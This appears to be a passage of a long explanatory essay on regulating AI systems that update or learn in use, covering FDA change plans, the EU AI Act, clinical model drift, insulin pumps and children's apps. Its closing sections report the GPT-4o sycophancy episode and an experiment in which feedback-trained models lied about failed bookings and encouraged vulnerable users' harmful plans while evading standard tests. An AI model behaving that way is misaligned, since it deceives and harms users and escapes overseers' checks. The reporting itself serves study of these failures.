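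The first version used only the scan. The update added a second model that also uses age, sex and the volume of air a patient can breathe out. If the breathing measurement is missing, the software uses the original model. The engineers trained the new model on data from the same patients used to develop the first version, then froze it for testing, so it does not learn in use.

To pass, the new version had to meet the statistical targets set for the original. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it detects, had to be significantly above 30%, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly rules out, significantly above 80%. It also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the original on either measure. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected 37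 of the 83, and the original detected 34. Among the other 217 patients, the new version gave three fewer false positives. It passed both comparisons, but the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

The ten-point margin was generous enough that, on its own, it could have allowed a version that detected the disease in about four fewer of the 83 patients, although that version would probably have missed the 30% target. The test cases also came from patient records from 2005 to 2018. They can be used to compare the two versions but can't show how either performs on today's patients or scanners. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well, so the update did not improve detection of the cases that are hardest to spot on a scan.

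Fibresolve's update shows that a manufacturer can foresee a worthwhile kind of change, write a test for it and make the change years later. The update is little evidence of how quickly such changes can be made. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, and the results for the second appeared in July 2026.

### Generative devices and the FDA's open questions

Generative models, which produce text or other open-ended output, fit this system poorly. A manufacturer can't list everything users may ask, and the model may belong to another company. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. The agency said the paper proposes no policy and isn't draft guidance.

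Regulators have little experience with generative AI devices. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found none that the FDA appeared to have authorised. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, reports one, made by UpDoc and cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. If so, a language model handled the conversation while the medical rules stayed the same.

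The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A device would undergo standard tests of its knowledge and safety before sale, followed by some form of confirmation in clinical use. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists possible forms of monitoring: repeating the standard tests, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of the supervising, according to Innolitics.

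Each kind of monitoring detects different faults. Repeating the same test questions can reveal a change in the model, but not in the patients. Clinicians who review real conversations can notice new kinds of patient, but only among the cases they sample.

Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study done before sale covers one version and one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. The firm makes its money helping manufacturers get devices to market, and it openly counts lower costs among the benefits. Its argument still has force for faults that soon become obvious. But hospitals can take years to notice others, as with the lead-test alert in Boston, and monitoring is a poor substitute for testing if patients are harmed in the meantime.

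*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises two practical objections. First, current quality rules require manufacturers to check a device again when they change its design, but a generative device may change continuously, or its performance may decline without any distinct change. Second, the FDA doesn't explain how manufacturers should decide what a device with open-ended outputs has to achieve, and they can't set a pass mark without knowing this. Lenz adds that, for other devices, the FDA has offered to accept evidence collected after sale instead of before, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so.

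Changes to the underlying model are harder still, because the device manufacturer may neither make them nor hear about them. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes, which ones they could just document, and which should need authorisation first, possibly through a PCCP. Covington notes that technical controls and contracts with the model's developer could help. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a performance test every night, which would catch an unannounced replacement within about a day if the test covered whatever had changed.

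The FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary, confidential file in which a model's developer would describe the model to the agency. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, and the file might include a commitment to give notice of updates. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a voluntary file would not require them to.

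The FDA asks whether AI agents need extra testing or oversight because they carry out several steps alone, use outside tools and give people fewer chances to intervene. One of its proposed tests would check whether an agent recognises a tool's errors and stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for an agent would have to cover its tools and stored memory as well as its model.

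Comments closed on 19 October 2026. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the exercise would inform future guidance. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years, since the final guidance on PCCPs came more than five years after the 2019 discussion paper.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't ban AI systems that learn during use. It defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and its explanatory text describes adaptiveness as the ability to learn and change during use. A system doesn't have to be adaptive to fall under the Act.

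The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law, and listed uses such as credit scoring and some tools for courts and schools. Before sale, the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements that include accuracy, data and human oversight.

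Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, however, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

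Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. A manufacturer can't meet this requirement by planning its updates well, because a feedback loop can distort the data it plans to retrain on.

The EU exception works much like a PCCP, but the Act is vaguer about what a provider must document. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. One company might describe each retraining, its data and its pass mark, while another might only promise to retrain every quarter and keep sensitivity above 85%. The paper also finds no direct equivalent of "substantial modification" in EU device law. A manufacturer could therefore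 plan an update properly under the AI Act and still need approval from a notified body, one of the organisations that assess devices for the EU market.

Outside medicine, the EU AI Act lets providers carry out their own conformity assessments for most of the listed uses, including credit scoring. A company that builds a credit model can therefore decide which future changes to plan for, judge its own plan adequate, and later rely on that plan to avoid a new assessment. Authorities can inspect the documents afterwards, but nobody outside the company has to accept the plan before the model begins to change.

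Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for medical devices and other regulated products. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Manufacturers of medical devices therefore don't yet have to comply, and nobody knows how detailed a plan notified bodies will accept.

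### Who benefits, and what a plan can foresee

Manufacturers benefit most directly from advance approval, because they avoid repeated applications. Patients benefit if manufacturers use that freedom to release improvements sooner, and the worked example of when waiting is worthwhile gives an idea of how much. In that example, a 30-day review caught every bad update but lost 24 units of benefit through delay. A pre-approved test that took five days would lose only four units through delay, but it would also let some bad updates through, with an expected loss of 40 units multiplied by the share it missed. The quicker test is better overall if it catches more than half of the bad updates.

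It is hard for outsiders to verify that a manufacturer's test catches that many, because the manufacturer gathers the data, runs the test and decides whether the update has passed. The FDA requires records and can act against a manufacturer that departs from its plan, but it does not intend to review properly planned changes again when the manufacturer next applies. The agency has judged the method but may never see the results, so it relies on the manufacturer to apply the method honestly.

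Low uptake also limits the benefit. According to Eglovitch, Dabek and colleagues call it a possible missed opportunity and suspect as yet unidentified barriers. They found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, so unfamiliarity with the FDA doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Manufacturers may also be put off by having to design and defend tests for changes they may never make. For a device that rarely needs a significant update, applying again when it does could easily be cheaper.

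Critics can also doubt that anyone can foresee the most valuable changes. The monitor that learned to predict instability supports this doubt, since the FDA would require a new application for its most valuable improvement. That requirement seems right to me for safety, because a prediction can prompt treatment in a patient who is still stable, and nobody had tested whether such treatment helps. But it limits advance approval mostly to better versions of what a device already does.

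A manufacturer can plan a response to a problem without foreseeing its cause. A plan to retrain whenever accuracy falls below a set level works whether the cause is a new scanner, an older group of patients or something nobody has thought of. Nobody expected the change in image format that made the kidney model fail in its silent trial, but a manufacturer could have written the retraining that followed and its test into a plan beforehand.

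A plan can't ensure that anyone notices the problem. The amiodarone alert in Boston failed for years because no one realised that a drug's code had changed, and a pre-approved test helps only if something prompts a person or a program to run it. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's national database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. The retraining triggers missing from the radiology summaries are therefore among the most important parts of a plan.

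Manufacturers could prepare for more unexpected situations by writing broader plans, but a regulator can check less of what a broad plan would permit. A plan that allowed retraining on any new data that improves performance would permit almost any change, including changes that help the average patient but harm a small group. The FDA prefers a short list of specific changes, though it says more comprehensive testing could support a longer one.

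## The case for systems that keep learning in use

When the FDA first proposed change plans in April 2019, some scholars thought it was planning for the wrong risk. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) described the "update problem": whether a regulator that finds an AI system safe should authorise only the version it examined or also allow the system to learn. Drugs don't usually raise this problem, because a pill stays the same after approval.

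Babic and colleagues argued that choosing between locked and adaptive systems does not address the main dangers. A model's performance depends on its patients as well as its code, so a locked model can become unsafe even though its code stays the same. They wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes.

They were arguing for closer monitoring, which is compatible with keeping every change under human control. Supporters of learning in use go further and argue that if a model gets worse as its surroundings change, a hospital that keeps it fixed is responsible for the resulting harm, just as it would be for harm from a bad update.

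### How a fixed model goes out of date

A risk model ranks patients and gives each one a probability of having a condition. The model is well calibrated if those probabilities match what happens. For example, about 80% of the patients with a predicted risk of 80% should turn out to have the condition, as Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) explain in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of deteriorating and another 100 a 20% risk. In its first year, 10 patients in the first group and 20 in the second deteriorate, so the model is well calibrated. A few years later the hospital is admitting sicker patients, and the numbers rise to 15 and 30, but the model still predicts 10% and 20%. It still ranks the two groups in the right order, and its AUROC rises slightly, from 0.60 to 0.61. But if nurses make an extra visit to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 25%,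 the second group gets no extra visits, even though its real risk is now 30%.

The classic evidence of this comes from hospitals for US military veterans. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) describes seven models built from 2003 admissions and tested on admissions from each of the next nine years. All seven kept ranking patients well but overpredicted risk. The error grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in two machine-learning models, a random forest and a neural network. How quickly a fixed model goes out of date therefore depends partly on how it was built.

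*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One system predicted which inpatients would deteriorate. Its AUROC was 0.82 before release, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed almost nothing in the first six months. Its calibration slope fell much faster over the same periods, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.71, ignoring any shift in the overall level of risk, patients with a predicted risk of 80% would have an actual risk of about 73%, and those with a predicted risk of 20% would have an actual risk of about 27%.

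The drop in calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. In the two systems used in acute care, recent vital signs and laboratory results were increasingly missing when the software calculated a risk. Kopanitsa can't show that the missing data caused the decline, and four systems in one organisation are a small sample. But if missing data was the cause, the best remedy might be to get laboratory results into the record sooner, which retraining would not do.

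### Fixed and retrained models on the same data

The most useful comparison for this dispute comes from a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used data from 409,307 emergency department visits. When a child arrives, its model estimates the chance that the child will need a bed. The hospital can add up these probabilities to estimate how many beds it will need. For example, three children with chances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 are expected to need 1.2 beds.

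The researchers replayed five years of visits in time order and compared a model that never changed with nine retraining schedules, from once a week to once every three years. The fixed model's forecast was wrong by an average of 2.7 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day from its emergency department. It predicted too few admissions, so managers who relied on it would have had too few beds ready. With weekly retraining, the average error in 2024 was 1.8 beds.

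Over the whole five years, the average error was 2.57 beds with weekly retraining, 2.73 with monthly, 4.08 with yearly and 7.69 with none. Yearly retraining achieved about 71% of the improvement that weekly retraining did, and monthly retraining achieved 97%. The difference between weekly and monthly was not statistically significant. That doesn't prove the two are equally good, but a bed manager would hardly notice a difference of 0.16 beds a day.

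*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports a similar simulation for another emergency triage model, covering 2018 to 2023. The average AUROC was 0.875 for the unchanged model, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Retraining improved the model's ranking of patients, but retraining twice as often did not improve it further.

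Some models hardly degrade, at least for a while. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* compared three versions of a model on cases from 2023: the original, one retrained from scratch, and one updated incrementally with the previous year's data. All three performed about equally well, probably because rates of resistance had barely changed. One year is a short test, but the result gives hospitals a reason to measure drift before they pay to correct it.

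In all these comparisons, researchers ran the models on past records, and nobody acted on the predictions. The results are good evidence that models need updating, but they can't show what happens when a model's advice changes the treatment of patients it later learns from.

### Proposals for clinical systems that learn

In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) make the fullest case for letting medical AI learn in use. They argue that hospitals treat AI like a drug, testing one version and then freezing it, and that this works poorly for language models. A language model can learn from its users' corrections. Its results also depend on how doctors word their questions, so patient outcomes can change even when the weights are frozen. And when a hospital runs dozens of interacting models, it can learn little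 about how they will work together by testing each one alone.

The proposed alternative, "dynamic deployment", treats the model, its users, the interface and the update process as one system. The hospital tracks outcomes such as readmission within 30 days, doctors' time per note and patient satisfaction. That feedback can then drive changes to the weights, the prompts, the limits on outputs or staff training. A frozen model is the special case in which all the feedback is switched off. The hospital can also keep a control group without the system, so that the deployment serves as a clinical trial.

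Rosenthal and colleagues point to a precedent more than 30 years old. In some early-stage drug trials, a statistical model updates after each patient's result and helps choose the next patient's treatment. Regulators and ethics committees already accept this. It is a good precedent for updating a rule while treating people, but a weaker one for routine care, because people in a drug trial have agreed to take part in an experiment with a written protocol and an end date.

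*Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues, 2024) considers whether treating someone with a system that learns from the result counts as research. If it does, the hospital may need the patient's consent and an ethics committee's approval. That would be manageable for a trial with a few hundred participants, but much harder for software that reads every patient's record.

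Rosenthal and colleagues also concede that some uses are unsuitable for continual learning. Diagnosis from images has a predictable structure, so they expect it to gain less than note writing would. They think the risks might outweigh the benefits in surgical robots and in systems that act with no human in the loop.

Proposals from 2026 give software more control over its own learning. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) presents DxEvolve, an AI agent that works through a diagnosis by requesting examinations and searching outside sources. After each case, it writes a short lesson on how the illness presented and what to investigate, which it retrieves when a similar patient appears. The argument for DxEvolve is that doctors become experts by remembering cases, so people should judge a diagnostic agent partly by how reliably it improves with experience.

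Zhu and colleagues consider this kind of memory the most mature form of self-improvement in medical AI. It is attractive largely because expert labels are scarce and expensive, and specialists often disagree, while a hospital's computers produce signals such as measurements and treatment results all day. An agent that learned from those signals could pick up facts that textbooks don't contain, such as which settings on the local scanner produce false nodules.

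But a system that learns can go out of date too. If the hospital replaces that scanner, the agent's notes about false nodules become misleading, and the agent may keep using them. Zhu and colleagues recommend labelling each memory with the conditions under which the agent acquired it and pausing learning when incoming cases differ too much from a reference set. Updating the weights carries a related risk, which Guan and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. A model trained on new patients may lose its ability to recognise a rare disease.

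Some systems described as self-evolving still need people to decide what they learn. *PICE* (2026) proposes a way for an image-recognition model to learn to recognize new diseases without keeping old patients' images, which helps protect privacy. But the model can't discover a new disease by itself. Someone has to define the category before training begins, so the method could fit easily into an offline process.

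### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Medicine already has one widely used kind of device that tunes itself, the automated insulin delivery system. It combines a glucose sensor worn on the skin, a pump, and software that decides how much background insulin to give. People with type 1 diabetes use it because their bodies produce little or no insulin.

A fixed insulin dose would quickly go out of date. *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements* followed newly diagnosed children who used such a system. Their average daily insulin needs more than doubled within 48 months, and the amount they needed also varied by more than 20% from one day to the next.

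The Omnipod 5 insulin pump adapts at two speeds. Every five minutes, it predicts the user's glucose an hour ahead and adjusts the flow of insulin by a fixed rule, as a thermostat does with heat. It tunes itself when the user replaces the disposable pump, or pod, usually at least every three days. The software then recalculates a baseline rate from the person's recent insulin use, giving the latest days the most weight.

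As a simplified example, suppose each recalculation moves the baseline halfway towards the child's average need over the past three days. If the need rises from 20 to 24 units a day and stays there, the baseline goes to 22, then 23, then 23.5. If the need rises for only three days because the child is ill, the baseline goes to 22, then falls to 21 and 20.5. The pump adjusts to a lasting change within about a week, and the effect of a temporary one gradually fades.

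Specialists' guidance differs on how many days of past data the real software uses. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a statement from European and paediatric diabetes societies, says it uses six days. *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, a guideline from the German and Austrian societies, says the last 12 to 15 days have the strongest influence. A doctor who wants to know how soon the pump will adjust after an illness could get two different answers.

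The adjustments have firm limits. The user or doctor, not the software, picks a glucose target between 110 and 150 mg/dL. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* notes that the software also caps the adaptive rate. If the pump receives no glucose readings for more than 20 minutes, it can fall back to the lower of the adaptive rate and the manually programmed rate. The lower rate is safer in the short term because too much insulin can make someone lose consciousness within hours.

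People also still make some decisions. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, young people kept the Omnipod 5 in automated mode a median of 97% of the time, but they or their carers requested nearly five extra doses a day.

Pregnancy exposes the weaknesses of this arrangement. The recommended fasting glucose is below 95 mg/dL, but the pump's lowest target is 110, so some women may do better if they turn the automated mode off at night. Insulin needs drop at birth, so a pump that had learned from the last days of pregnancy would start with far too high a rate. In two cases, the pumps were returned to pre-pregnancy settings before delivery, and neither woman developed low blood sugar afterwards. Someone who knew the birth was coming had to make that change, because the pump could not have predicted the birth from past readings.

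A competing system, developed in Cambridge, leaves more to the software. According to *Impact of Ultra-Rapid Insulin on Boost and Ease-Off*, the user enters a body weight and a total daily dose, and the algorithm works out how sensitive the person is to insulin and how long each dose lasts. Users can set the glucose target from 80 to 198 mg/dL. When they expect to need more insulin, for instance during an illness, they can also press "Boost", and the algorithm will assume a need about 35% higher.

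The results are good, but they don't isolate the value of the learning. In the Omnipod 5's main three-month trial, published in 2021, children's glucose stayed in the healthy range for about 16 percentage points more of the day than under their previous treatment, and adults' glucose for about nine points more. The trial had no control group, and it tested the five-minute adjustments and the slower self-tuning together. Adaptation also has limits. The newly diagnosed children used an adaptive system throughout, but their time in the healthy range still fell from 82% to 65% over the four years.

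### Prompts that learn when to interrupt

Researchers have also tested learning systems in settings where mistakes do little harm. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, decides up to five times a day whether to send a suggestion. It then counts the person's steps over the next half-hour to see whether the suggestion worked.

The first version chose at random and did not learn. In a six-week trial published in 2019, with 37 adults in the analysis, a suggestion added about 35 steps on average, or 14%. This result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was much larger at the start and faded over the weeks, so a prompt that works in the first week may be useless by the sixth. A later version used reinforcement learning to update its estimates every night from each person's responses.

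Oralytics applies the same idea to brushing teeth. A sensor in the toothbrush records how long and how hard the person brushes, and the app decides twice a day whether to send a message. In a trial from 2023 to 2024, the software updated its model once a week, but the chance of sending a message had to stay between 20% and 80%. If the algorithm failed, the app could use a schedule prepared in advance.

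Those percentages allow the app to keep learning as well as protecting its users. An app that always sent a message in the evening could never learn whether people would have brushed anyway. To keep learning, it must sometimes choose the option it currently rates as worse. In a toothbrushing app, that means a missed reminder, but in a trial of a cancer drug, some patients would get the treatment the software rated as worse. Chakraborty accepts that ethics and safety must restrict such experiments.

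The trials randomised individual messages, so researchers could measure the effect of one message on the next half-hour or the next brushing. They show that live adaptation is feasible and can be kept within limits, but they are weak evidence that it works better than a good fixed schedule, because they did not randomly assign people to one or the other.

### When live adaptation works

Insulin pumps and health prompts have these conditions in common:

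- The result appears quickly, and the software measures it directly. A glucose reading arrives within minutes and is very close to what the doctor cares about.
- Each change is small and has a limit that the software can't move.
- A mistake mostly affects one person. Oralytics is a partial exception, because it learned from all its participants together, so a bad update could have reached everyone in the trial.
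- There is something safe to fall back on, such as a rate set by hand or sending no message.

The alert in the invented hospital met only some of the conditions on this list. Its threshold moved in small steps, but it had no overall limit or safe setting to return to, and each change applied to everyone on the wards.

Many important medical uses fail the first condition. In the systems that Kopanitsa studied, staff typically knew within one to three days whether a patient had gone to intensive care. They needed three to 14 days to tell whether a patient had developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and two to eight weeks to confirm a diagnosis in the specialist clinics. In those clinics, a model that updated every night could change dozens of times before its developers knew whether the first change had helped. In screening for slow-growing cancers, a missed tumour may not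 come to light for years.

Developers can get faster feedback by using less direct measures of success. Zhu and colleagues list the checks that a medical agent could learn from, from fastest to slowest. Software can check within milliseconds whether the tumour size in a report matches the outline on the scan, and can also quickly check whether the report follows the required template. A laboratory result showing whether the tumour is cancerous takes days to months, and evidence of whether the patient did better takes longer. The quick checks mostly establish that a report is consistent and complete, so a report with a wrong diagnosis can still pass them.

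Outside medicine, a lender may wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repays. A tutoring program can record within seconds whether a child got an answer right, but that doesn't show whether the child will still understand the topic next year. Child-protection agencies don't get quick feedback, and they have no harmless fallback because both a needless visit and a missed one can hurt a family.

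Even a good fallback works only if someone or something detects the fault. A pump can detect that its sensor has stopped sending readings, but a diagnostic model has a much harder time detecting that its advice has become wrong, because a wrong answer has the same format as a right one.

### Why not just retrain on a schedule?

Supporters of fixed versions can accept nearly all the evidence on drift and still reject online self-tuning, because drift is a reason to monitor and update a model but not to let updates go live without approval. In the Perth results, monthly retraining did almost as well as weekly, which supports their position because a person can review twelve updates a year.

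The Perth study didn't test the delay that review would add. If the hospital retrained every month and took another month to approve the result, the model in use would always be between one and two months old. The study did test retraining every two months, where the model also gets up to two months old, and the average error was 2.88 beds, only 0.31 beds worse than with weekly retraining. A month of review would therefore probably reduce accuracy only slightly at this hospital, and the break-even calculation favours review unless bad updates are very rare or nearly harmless.

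Surgical models seem to need correcting even less often. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and ran them on a further ten years of data, covering 1.74 million operations in all. An automatic detector triggered an update whenever calibration got worse, and a statistical test then picked the smallest adjustment that would help. Over the ten years, the model for deaths needed two corrections, the one for pneumonia four and the one for readmissions six, few enough that a committee could easily have reviewed them all.

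Davis and colleagues compared how the models performed for Black and white patients and for women and men. The updates improved accuracy overall, but their effect on the gaps between groups was unpredictable. Where the gaps had started to change, updating closed some and widened others. The automatic procedure measured performance only across the whole population, so it would have installed both kinds of update.

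Supporters of learning in use answer that hospitals could retrain their models regularly but mostly don't. Rosenthal and colleagues found few deployed medical models that are updated periodically, and only a small minority of AI devices have an FDA-authorised plan for changes. If the realistic alternative to automatic learning is a model that hasn't been updated for five years, the fair comparison in Perth is between errors of 1.8 and 10.6 beds. I think this is a strong argument against the way hospitals now run fixed models, but a weaker one for removing approval, because a hospital that has the resources to build a safe learning system also has the resources for a monthly review.

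Scheduled updates are less suited to sudden changes. Davis and colleagues describe a sepsis model that began to issue 43% more alerts early in the coronavirus pandemic, and its hospital temporarily turned it off. A monthly update might have arrived too late. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* recommends that hospitals update in response to rapid drift instead of waiting for an annual update. But an online system would have had to learn about a new disease from its first few patients, before their outcomes were known, so turning the model off was probably safer, though crude.

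Scheduled review is impractical for settings that differ from person to person. Someone who changes an insulin pod every three days gets about 120 new baseline rates a year, so a clinic with 500 such patients would have to approve about 60,000. The doctors would either stop reading them or leave patients on old doses. Instead, regulators and doctors approve the rule for adjusting the rate and its limits once, and the pump works within them. This works because the software needs to learn only a few numbers about one body and gets a new glucose reading every few minutes.

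## The case for limiting what may be optimised: services used by children

An insulin pump can tune itself safely partly because a doctor or the user picks the glucose level it aims for. A company that makes an app for children chooses for itself what the app optimises, and it may earn more by choosing time spent, return visits or high ratings. Supporters of limits on optimisation want to restrict that choice, even when the tuning is done offline.

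Suppose the maker of a reading app releases a new version every three months. Its staff try each version on a small group of children, check it for faults and unsuitable stories, and release it if the children spend longer in the app. Each release adds 5% to average daily use, which rises from 30 minutes to 44 in two years, although no single release adds much more than two minutes. The extra time might be reading, or it might come from cliffhangers and reminders at bedtime. The staff can't tell which because they measure only the minutes. If they also compared each version with the first one, as the FDA recommends for medical devices, they would notice the growth but still not know whether the children were sleeping less.

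Another app might retune itself every night, without anyone's approval, to bring back the words each child is about to forget. It changes far more often than the reading app and with less supervision, but it's hard to see how it could do much harm.

### Why children are different

Children mostly use apps that a parent or a school chose. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), usually known as COPPA, requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13. The parent agrees to a notice about data. If the app then retunes itself over the year, the child may end up using something quite different, but the consent still stands as long as the company handles the data in the same way.

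What people like is often not what is good for them, and children have had less time than adults to learn the difference. A company that tunes an AI system on users' approval assumes the two are the same. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even high-school students often lack the skills to manage their own learning, so they struggle to ask a chatbot for the help they need.

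The harms also take longer to appear than the scores do, and children's normal development hides them. A child's reading usually improves over a year whatever app the child uses. An app that slowed this improvement would still look successful to a company that only compared children's reading in September with their reading in June. To notice the harm, the company would need to compare them with similar children who didn't use the app.

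Concern about long-term harm is stronger than the evidence for it. One parent told the FTC that studies link time on social media with depression in teenagers, but the link could also arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. There is better evidence about how a system changes when its developers reward it for pleasing people.

### A tested and approved update that flattered its users

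OpenAI has described in unusual detail how an update to ChatGPT, a general service not made for children, went wrong in April 2025. The update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, markedly more sycophantic, which means it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

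OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. The training included reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. In April, OpenAI added another signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, indicates that such feedback already played some part in training, so the update seems to have increased its role.

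OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen without anyone choosing flattery. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If its share drops to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips when the main signal's share falls below two-thirds, and an engineer who adds a useful-looking new signal may not realise how close the model was to that point.

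In the review before release, the update generally did well on standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests before deployment tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the small number of real users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update.

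The measures in such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the training had just rewarded the model for getting good feedback. Good feedback in a trial therefore confirmed that the training had worked, but did not show whether training the model this way was a good idea.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

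OpenAI tuned this update offline and people approved it, so human approval does not by itself protect users from a bad training signal. The episode still gives some support to the case for fixed versions. Because the update arrived all at once, people could compare the model with the one they had used the week before, and OpenAI could return to the old version. If the model had become slightly more flattering every day for a year, its users might have got used to it.

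The expert testers were also right to have doubts. OpenAI could have used the same training signal and still stopped the release if it had given those doubts more weight. It promised to give such concerns more weight in future by adding tests for sycophancy and letting worries about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes a stronger objection from Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI answers that the data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both could be right, because staff could read the conversations that users disliked, work out what had failed and correct it without ever rewarding the model for users' approval.

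OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal, so how much user feedback contributed to the problem remains uncertain.

### Training a model on simulated approval

A controlled experiment had already tested the same mechanism. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to give more answers like those with a thumbs-up and fewer like those with a thumbs-down, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising. They wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four areas where they expected trouble.

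Within a few rounds the model was doing harm in all four areas:

- In therapy-style chats, users said that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked it to book a ticket, the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to lie that the booking had gone through.
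- When users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to think.

At first every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated that part of the experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. Those users' background details suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice.

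A simple count shows why training on user feedback leads a model to target vulnerable users. Suppose two of 100 conversations are with vulnerable users, who give a thumbs-up only when the model encourages a harmful plan, while the other 98 users give one only for sound advice. A model that always gives sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up, and one that always encourages the harmful plan earns two. To earn all 100, a model must tell the two kinds of user apart and encourage the harmful plan only with the vulnerable ones.

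Reviewers would struggle to notice this behaviour. They would need to read about 150 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one with a vulnerable user. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal it either, because the therapy model scored about the same as the original after training with 2% vulnerable users.

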